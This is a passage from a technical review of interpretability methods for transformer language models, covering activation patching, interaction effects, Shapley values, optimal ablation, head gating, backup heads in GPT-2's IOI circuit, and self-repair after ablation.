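Denoising compares the last two runs and measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 1 − 0 = 1

Noising compares the first two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the result the natural indirect effect (NIE), although Judea Pearl, who introduced that term, used it for the quantity they call PIE:

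NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 1 − 1 = 0

The difference between the two is the interaction effect (INT), so that NIE = PIE + INT:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

A raises the output by 1 when B is off and by 0 when B is on. INT is the second increase minus the first.

The pure direct effect is the effect that bypasses the component, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), and it is also 1 for A. The total effect of changing the prompt is PIE + PDE + INT = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Without the interaction term, INT, we would count the whole output twice, once for the route through A and once for the route through B, and the parts would add up to 2.

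The identity NIE = PIE + INT follows from the definitions, so it holds for any component in any model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that PIE is the effect through the component when every route around it stays at its corrupted value. PIE is "pure" in this sense, but that doesn't make it the component's true importance, since NIE measures the same component against a clean background instead of a corrupted one.

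INT vanishes under a simple condition. Everything after the component amounts to a function Ψ that turns the residual stream into the metric. Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean moves the stream by two steps: δM, which comes from the component, and δB, which comes from everything that bypasses it. Starting from the corrupted stream z′,

INT = [Ψ(z′ + δB + δM) − Ψ(z′ + δB)] − [Ψ(z′ + δM) − Ψ(z′)]

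The first bracket is the change in Ψ that δM makes with δB present, and the second is the change it makes without δB. If Ψ is affine, so that Ψ(z) = w·z + c, a given step changes Ψ by the same amount wherever the step starts. Both brackets then equal w·δM, and INT is zero.

INT therefore comes from the bends in Ψ. In the toy network, the bend is the cap at 1: raising A + B from 0 to 1 changes the output, and raising it from 1 to 2 does not. For a smooth function,

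INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB

where H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. INT is small if either step is small, so it tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. It is exactly zero for unit C, whose activation is the same on both inputs.

Some artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods have almost no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs that the tool Tracr had compiled into transformers, and INT was below 0.00001 everywhere in 99 of them. A method's success on such models is weak evidence that it will work on trained ones.

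### How far the two measures diverge in GPT-2

When two prompts are almost the same, noising and denoising rank heads in almost the same order. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.919 for IOI when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it named three different people. The correlation was sometimes lower still in larger models, at 0.15 for the three-name version of IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task where the answer must be a later year than the one in the prompt.

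High agreement doesn't mean the ranking is good. With the swapped names, noising ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26, although it ranked one of them, head 5.5, second with the three-name prompts. Similar prompts reduce INT, but they can also hide a mechanism that does the same thing on both.

These are the results for five heads with the three-name prompts, averaged over 1,000 pairs:

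| Head | Group | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

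Denoising assigns more importance to heads that carry the answer themselves. For example, patching head 9.9's clean output into a run on a sentence about other people inserts "Mary" directly. Noising the same head in a clean run has less effect, because the rest of the model, including backup heads, makes up for most of the loss. Noising head 9.6 slightly improves performance, because the rest of the model more than makes up for the loss.

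Noising ranks heads highly when other heads depend on their output. Head 8.6 steers the name movers away from "John", which doesn't help in a sentence that contains neither "John" nor "Mary". Keeping only the top 26 heads by denoising would therefore drop head 8.6 and eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, while keeping the top 26 by noising would drop head 9.6.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect. An average of 2.575 may therefore be a poor estimate of the effect for any one prompt pair.

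### Sets of components and the Shapley value

Scores for single components don't predict the effect of changing several at once. Noising A or B alone doesn't change the output, but noising both lowers it by 1. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number can describe the effect of the other 118 heads, because it depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is, they help, and corrupting them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name.

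The Shapley value averages over cases like these. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. To apply it to a network, a researcher adds the components one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the metric rises with each addition. A component's Shapley value is its average rise. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) argues for using it on neural networks because the values add up to the score of the full set, a component that never contributes gets zero, and when the scores on two tasks are summed, so are each component's values. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and also gives interchangeable components equal values.

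For the toy network with x = 1 and absent units set to zero, there are six orders:

- In ABC, BAC, ACB and BCA, the output rises from 0 to 1 when C arrives.
- In CAB, it rises when A arrives.
- In CBA, it rises when B arrives.

C's Shapley value is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each. Like the other measures, Shapley values depend on the replacement value. If absent units take their values from x = 0 instead, C is 1 whether or not it is present, so its Shapley value is 0. Whichever of A and B is added first gets the credit, so they get 1/2 each.

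| Measure | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation at x = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising (NIE) | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising (PIE) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction (INT) | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, absent units set to zero | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value, absent units set to their values at x = 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

No single score can serve every purpose, even in a network this small. A should score 0 if the goal is to shrink the network, because it can be removed without any loss, but more than 0 if the goal is to find where the network represents x. The Shapley value of 1/6 is a compromise that suits neither goal well, because it doesn't show that removing A is harmless while B remains but stops the behaviour once B is gone.

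The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample of orders. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability, describes Neuron Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou's method of this kind for neurons. Exact calculation is practical for very small groups. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide one head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which requires only eight combinations.

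### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the model could have done at the task without a given component. They point out that replacing the component's activation can do harm in two ways. It can delete information that later components need, which is what their question is about, and it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing.

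In the toy network, mean ablation sets A to 0.5 if both inputs are equally common. This causes no error when x = 1, but it raises the output from 0 to 0.5 when x = 0. The error comes entirely from spoofing rather than missing information, because B still has everything the network needs, and setting A to 0 causes no error on either input.

Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

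a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component is always a

The loss here is the distance between the ablated model's predictions and the original ones. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. They prove that no replacement that ignores the current input can give a lower loss. A random replacement's average loss is an average of the losses of the constants it can take, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. In the toy network, the best constant is 0 for A and 1 for C, and both units get an importance of 0.

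Li and Janson compared several replacement values with counterfactual ablation on IOI in GPT-2 small. Counterfactual ablation is a form of noising in which the second prompt has random new names, and they consider it the best of the earlier methods when a suitable second prompt exists.

| Replacement value | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) |
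|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero would have avoided almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation. A large effect under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model lost information it needed.

Optimal ablation can understate a component's importance because the constant, though the same for every input, can carry information about the task as a whole. If the answer to every prompt in the set were "Paris", the constant could supply "Paris", and a component that retrieves the answer would look unimportant. The method therefore needs inputs with varied answers.

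Later results have not settled whether optimal ablation is better in practice. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small differed from the full model by 0.03 when the search used counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation, where 0 is a perfect match. The benchmark also used counterfactual ablation for scoring, which favoured that method, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. To save computation, they fitted the constants for optimal ablation separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson fitted the two together.

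Some researchers still prefer zero ablation, which is a reasonable choice for someone who plans to delete the heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses it to find out what happens when a group of heads is completely off, and leaves optimal ablation to future work.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, treat differences between the results of different replacement values as informative. They divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, with each layer's attention block and MLP as separate groups, and replaced each group's output at the final token either with zero or with its output on another prompt. On questions about facts, the first MLP layer ranked first of the 24 by their swap-based method but ninth under zero ablation. For example, the model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they replaced the layer's output with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo"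 fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

They then varied what the two prompts had in common. When the prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as ownership or location), the swap had an effect of 0.214 on their scale. The effect fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. The layer therefore seems to carry information about which relation the prompt asks for. On IOI the pattern reversed, and zeroing the layer did more harm than swapping its output.

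Li and Janson would presumably count much of the swap's effect as spoofing. I don't think the two views conflict. If a false signal from the layer changes the model's output, that is good evidence that later components read the layer's output, but much weaker evidence that the model would fail without the signal.

The replacement value seems to matter less for large effects. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, the accuracy drops for whole circuits of heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the five heads most important for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Rankings of single components depend more on the replacement value. Gong and colleagues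 tried to find the IOI circuit's backup heads by ablating one head at a time, and scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance.

Approximations introduce further differences. Patching every component separately is slow, so many researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Li and Subramani compared two such methods and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. Part of this gap may come from the direction of patching, because they ran one of the methods in a way that approximates denoising. The ranking of methods can also change with the choice of replacement. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods which did well when the replacement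 came from another input did much worse under zero ablation.

### Learned gates over attention heads

All the rankings above, except the Shapley value, come from changing one component while the others stay in place. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts every head at once. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, so a head can be partly ablated, and leaves the model's weights fixed. Gradient descent then finds the gates that best preserve or improve the model's predictions on a task.

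A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head might be useful or might make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head whose gate stays high both times is facilitating, and one whose gate stays low both times is interfering. If the gate is high in the first fit and low in the second, the head is irrelevant. The method needs no second prompt, so it also works on tasks such as long mathematics problems, for which a matching corrupted prompt is hard to write.

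Nam and colleagues applied this method to four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On a set of syntax tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% were in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% were facilitating in all ten. They conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's contribution depends on which others are active.

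The toy network would behave in the same way. With the gates pushed towards 0, one run could keep A and drop B, and another could keep B and drop A. A would then be facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others, while C would be facilitating in all of them. The gates thus distinguish components that belong to only some sufficient sets from components that belong to every one, which a single ablation score does not do. However, like zero ablation, they score C as fully important although it carries no information about x.

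Nam and colleagues also fitted gates on five simple word tasks to stop a Llama model from inferring a task from examples while preserving its ability to follow a written instruction. On a sixth task not used in the fitting, accuracy with examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. But when the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 21%. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the gates show which heads matter but not what those heads compute, and recommend using the gates alongside experiments that test a specific hypothesis.

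## Components that do a job but are not needed for it

When an ablation leaves a model's behaviour intact, it is natural to conclude that the ablated component plays no part in that behaviour. Written out, the argument is:

1. Removing component X left the behaviour intact.
2. If X played a part in the behaviour, removing X would have changed it.
3. So X plays no part in the behaviour.

The argument is valid, so if its conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. The first premise is an experimental result, and a coarse metric such as accuracy can make it seem true when it isn't. The second premise, a general claim about causes, assumes that no other component was already doing the same job and that none would start doing it once X was gone. In a trained network, either assumption may be false.

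### Overdetermination and preemption

The second premise comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, in which an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. An ablation tests the second condition. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers have adopted this theory without allowing for its known problems.

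One problem is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient for it. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither throw. Yet it would be absurd to say that neither rock broke the bottle.

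In preemption, one cause produces an effect before another can. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's reaches it, her throw caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory that handles such cases better. Roughly, C is a cause of E if E depends on C once certain other factors are held fixed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes this as allowing partial interventions, which leave a chosen set of variables undisturbed. Holding Billy's throw at "no throw" makes the breaking depend on Suzy's throw, and vice versa. Versions of the theory differ on whether each throw is then a cause or the two are a joint cause. In the preemption case, holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock hit nothing makes the breaking depend on Suzy's throw and not on Billy's.

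The toy network from earlier sections, whose output is C × min(1, A + B), is a case of overdetermination, because when x is 1, A matters only if B is held at 0. It becomes a case of preemption if B copies x only when A outputs 0. When x is 1, A is then on and B is off. Zeroing A leaves the output at 1 because B turns on, and zeroing B leaves it at 1 because B was already at 0. Both units have an importance of 0, even though only A produced the output. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that A "plays no part". That conclusion is true of B in this run, but a researcher who ignored B could not explain what happens when A fails.

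Mueller classes the backup heads in the IOI circuit as a case of preemption, and says that ordinary ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup. Ablation finds the first cause only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup fully replaces the first cause, as B does here, ablation misses both.

Mueller also wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that work in parallel usually add to one another's effects, so each has a measurable effect. But that effect can be very small if a later neuron is already close to its maximum. Researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they may discard such a component.

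A component can also do a job for another component without much effect on the output. Lewis allowed C to cause E through a chain of dependences, but Mueller points out that the last event in such a chain doesn't always depend on the first. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have survived without it.

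In a similar case, researchers studying how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists found a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item. They found nothing that fed into it because they had measured effects only on the output. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead, and found features that help build it. Some respond to particular numbers, some to lists of numbers, and others to increasing sequences.

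### How much the IOI backup heads matter

Gong and colleagues measured redundancy in the IOI circuit by zeroing the three name mover heads, the eight backup heads, and then all eleven together. On their prompts, the intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
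| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict, whereas for random sets of the same size the separate effects added up almost exactly. Removing either group alone has an effect of about 0.3, which by the argument above would suggest that neither matters much. The model also has other ways to find the answer, since without these heads it keeps about half of the logit difference and still ranks the right name higher on 71% of prompts.

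Removing the name movers reduces the logit difference only slightly, but it greatly changes which heads produce it. In the intact model, the name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, the backups contribute 0.57, and the other 133 heads together contribute −0.77. After the name movers are zeroed, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the total increase.

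To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

In the intact model, the backup heads' role is easier to detect than their importance. From the final position, they place an average of 19% of their attention on the correct name, compared with 3% for other heads. Head 10.6 places 29% of its attention there but directly contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. Its contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are removed.

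### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups, conditional co-ablation, measures every head's effect twice. The researcher first chooses a set S of components to remove, here the three name movers, and then does the following for each remaining head u:

1. Run the intact model, then run it with u ablated. The change in the logits is u's effect with S present.
2. Run the model with S ablated, then with both S and u ablated. The change is u's effect with S absent.
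3. Convert each change into a single number, E, and subtract the first from the second.

score(u) = E(effect of u with S absent) − E(effect of u with S present)

E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally adds nothing to E, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

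In the original toy network, let x be 1, let S contain only A, and let E be the squared change in the output. Zeroing B changes the output by 0 when A is present and by 1 when A is removed, so B scores 1. Zeroing C changes the output by 1 in both cases, so C scores 0. The subtraction separates backups from components that the network always needs.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are undetectable by ordinary scores. Their proof constructs a model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, which both have an activation of 1. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is absent. The logits are

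z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where z₀ is the contribution of everything else and w is what S normally adds. Component n does not appear in the formula. With S present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b changes nothing, and neither does adjusting it slightly, so b has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as n. No score that depends only on these three measurements can rank one above the other. With S absent, the bracket equals b. Ablating b now removes w, while ablating n still does nothing.

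A second proof shows that the change in u's effect on the logits is the sum of all pairwise and higher-order interactions between u and members of S. The method measures only this sum, so it doesn't show which name mover a backup replaces.

To test the method, they ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and calculated the chance that a known backup ranks above a head that is not one. A random ranking would give a chance of 0.5.

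| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time, name movers present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method, name movers present | 0.665 |
| Ablating one head at a time, name movers absent | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| How closely a head's output strength varies with the name movers' (no ablation) | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name (no ablation) | 0.96 |

The last two rows show that the first proof covers only scores computed from a single component's activation, gradient and ablation effect. The intact model can still contain other evidence of a backup, and GPT-2 small contains a lot of it. However, the attention ranking works only for someone who already knows what a name mover looks like.

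The advantage of conditional co-ablation also depends partly on using zero ablation. With mean ablation it scored 0.974, but its lead over ablating one head at a time narrowed from 0.34 to 0.22. Backups are rare, so even a high score allows errors at the top of the ranking. The top eight heads by conditional co-ablation included four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included six.

Gong and colleagues checked several other explanations for the result:

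- **Any similar damage might expose the backups.** They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of 0.40.
- **The method might simply favour late layers**, since all eight backups are in the last three. Within those layers it still scored 0.909, compared with 0.691 for ablating one head at a time.
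- **Ablation changes how the model rescales the residual stream**, which could inflate other heads' effects. Holding the scale fixed raised the score to 0.983.
- **The test might be circular**, because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list of five likely backups using only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, and ablating one head at a time scored 0.444.

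These checks are good evidence that the method works on this circuit, but evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Across twelve tests with four groups of heads, the rank correlation between a head's score and the compensation it provided averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method chose did more damage than random heads when removed along with the main induction heads, but a gradient-based method that used only the intact model did slightly better on average. The researcher also has to know beforehand which set to remove.

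### Backups that do not take over

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same eight backup heads and found that the effect of several on the logit difference hardly changes when the name movers are removed. They removed heads by replacing their activations with those from sentences about other people, rather than by zeroing them. They compared each backup head's effect before and after removing the name movers.

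| Head | What Wang and colleagues observed | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and writes in its favour | −0.359 | +0.237 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally | +0.052 | +0.312 |
| 10.6 | Behaves like a name mover | +0.177 | +0.274 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally | +0.045 | +0.111 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes against it | +0.336 | +0.364 |
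| 10.1 | Behaves like a name mover | +0.110 | +0.127 |
| 9.0 | Behaves like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.10 | Behaves like a name mover | +0.113 | +0.098 |

Only four of the eight backup name movers behave like name movers, and three of those four change by less than 0.02. Among the other four, head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the task to helping with it. The label "backup name mover" covers both a head's role (it copies names as the name movers do) and its importance (it matters more when they are gone). In this experiment, only head 10.6 clearly fits both.

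The three unresponsive heads have less effect on clean prompts than on corrupted ones. This would normally suggest that something else duplicates their work, but it doesn't seem to be the name movers.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gong and colleagues. The backups' combined contribution can rise steeply even if only a few of them respond. Wang and colleagues also selected the eight heads by the size of their direct effect after the name movers were removed, not by how much that effect had grown, so a head that had contributed all along could qualify. The replacement value may matter too, since a zeroed name mover writes nothing while a patched one may write a different name. But the replacement value is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because conditional co-ablation still scored 0.961 when Gong and colleagues used resampled activations.

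MLP blocks can also be redundant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the answer must be a later year. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered their measure of performance by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate drops, 0.891. Earlier researchers had described the early MLPs as mostly a chain, with each relying on those before it, but they had not ablated combinations. In a pure chain, each block would matter less once another was gone, so the combined drop would be smaller than the sum.

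### Several circuits for one behaviour

If different components can do the same job, a search for the components behind a behaviour may have more than one correct answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this on small groups of neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz used questions that required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only for the first step. This made the models prefer the first-step answer, such as "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions, whereas doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

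Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the model's preferred answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less sure of the right answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. The experiment shows that different neurons can change an answer, but not that different neurons normally produce it. Part of the effect was disruption, because activations from unrelated two-step questions also weakened the right answer.

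Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives to whole circuits. They treated GPT-2 as a network of about 32,500 connections between components and searched for a small set that could perform IOI with all the others set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and the model picked the right name every time with either one. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either set. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared at least once, but only 11 appeared every time.

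Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many mechanisms for the task, and that these operate at the same time in the normal model rather than serving as backups. One of their results casts doubt on the second claim. A set of three connections, running from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7 and on to the output, picks the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. But in the full model, head 10.7 lowers the right name's score. A plausible explanation is that the isolated head, with nothing to direct its attention, attends to all positions equally and lowers the score of every name it finds. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" is lowered more and "Mary" is chosen. If so, the three connections solve the task by a method that the full model doesn't use, and a set that works in isolation isn't necessarily part of how the model works.

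The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues used a different search method to compare this kind of criterion with one that required a circuit to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The overlap between the least similar pair of IOI circuits was 6% under the first criterion and 34% under the second.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found many circuits but concluded that they implement a single computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs with equally common words. But connections found only with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the connections shared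 by most circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a search method that removes connections one at a time. If two connections are redundant, small differences in the data can determine which one remains. They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two different rules. The circuits in those models differed in both structure and function.

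The two papers reach different conclusions about how many mechanisms there are, perhaps partly because their methods differ. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap and mostly required only the right name, while Bayat Makou and colleagues required a close match to the model's full output. Both found that a list of connections from one search is not unique. The choice of component also affects consistency. Li and Subramani found that circuits of individual neurons were more specific to a task than circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but far less consistent within a task.

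"The IOI circuit" is a harmless name for the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues listed, but it is misleading if it implies that only those heads can do the task or that no other head contributes to it. A more accurate claim would include the search method, the replacement value and the criterion for success. Bayat Makou and colleagues also recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. The resulting list is more stable, but it is more likely to include parts that have no substitute than parts like A and B in the toy network, which can substitute for each other.

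## How the rest of the network responds to an ablation

When a researcher ablates a component, every later component that reads its output receives a different input, and many change their own output. The measured drop in performance reflects both the loss of the component and these changes.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the second part by subtraction. Because the correct token's logit is very nearly a sum of direct effects, ablating a head would lower it by the head's direct effect if nothing else changed. Any difference must come from the rest of the network:

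self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who took 0.2 as the head's contribution would underestimate its direct effect by more than half.

The result can also be negative. If ablating the same head lowers the logit by 0.9, later components have added 0.4 to the drop. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. It can happen because later components depended on the head's output or because the replacement value caused them to produce the wrong output.

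### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues first noticed compensation in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and suggested that dropout during training might have caused it. In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt they ablated one layer's attention block or MLP at a time, using its outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements, and recorded the logit of the model's top answer.

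For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. This was unexpected because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output, which should make the total effect at least as large as the direct effect.

When researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention block in layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention blocks barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

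Attention blocks did more of the compensating after ablations in early layers than in later ones. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated attention block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs suppressing the top token less than usual. The name "Hydra effect", which suggests other components taking over, therefore describes only part of the result.

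The result shows that compensation doesn't require dropout. It doesn't explain why training would produce compensation when nobody ablates layers during ordinary use. McGrath's team conjectured that training sometimes breaks components and so favors models that can compensate, but they did not test this.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads rather than whole layers. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text instead of a narrow sample of factual prompts, and repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of all these models.

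Self-repair was incomplete, so ablating a head with a large direct effect usually still did some damage. Compensation for a single head could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rule.

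They thought that because compensation is incomplete, ablation could still be used just to sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they would usually stand out even if compensation hid much of their effect. Borderline components are harder to classify reliably because the amount of compensation varies between components.

### Three sources of self-repair

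One source involves no other component. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for slightly more. For a head with no attention or MLP block after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

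change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, the original logit is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, without any later component changing its output.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. This estimate is rough because the raw shares were too extreme to average, so they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%.

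The size of the rescaling effect also depends on the metric. Rescaling multiplies every logit, and therefore every logit difference, by the same factor. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 increases by 0.30, but a logit difference of 3 increases by only 0.06. A researcher can also remove the effect by holding S at its original value during the ablation.

Another source of self-repair is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's change anti-erasure.

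They traced much of this compensation to small numbers of neurons. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet on over 40% of the tokens where one head's direct effect was largest, a single last-layer neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect. The neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. The strongest compensators are only part of the response, because many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, with effects that largely cancelled out.

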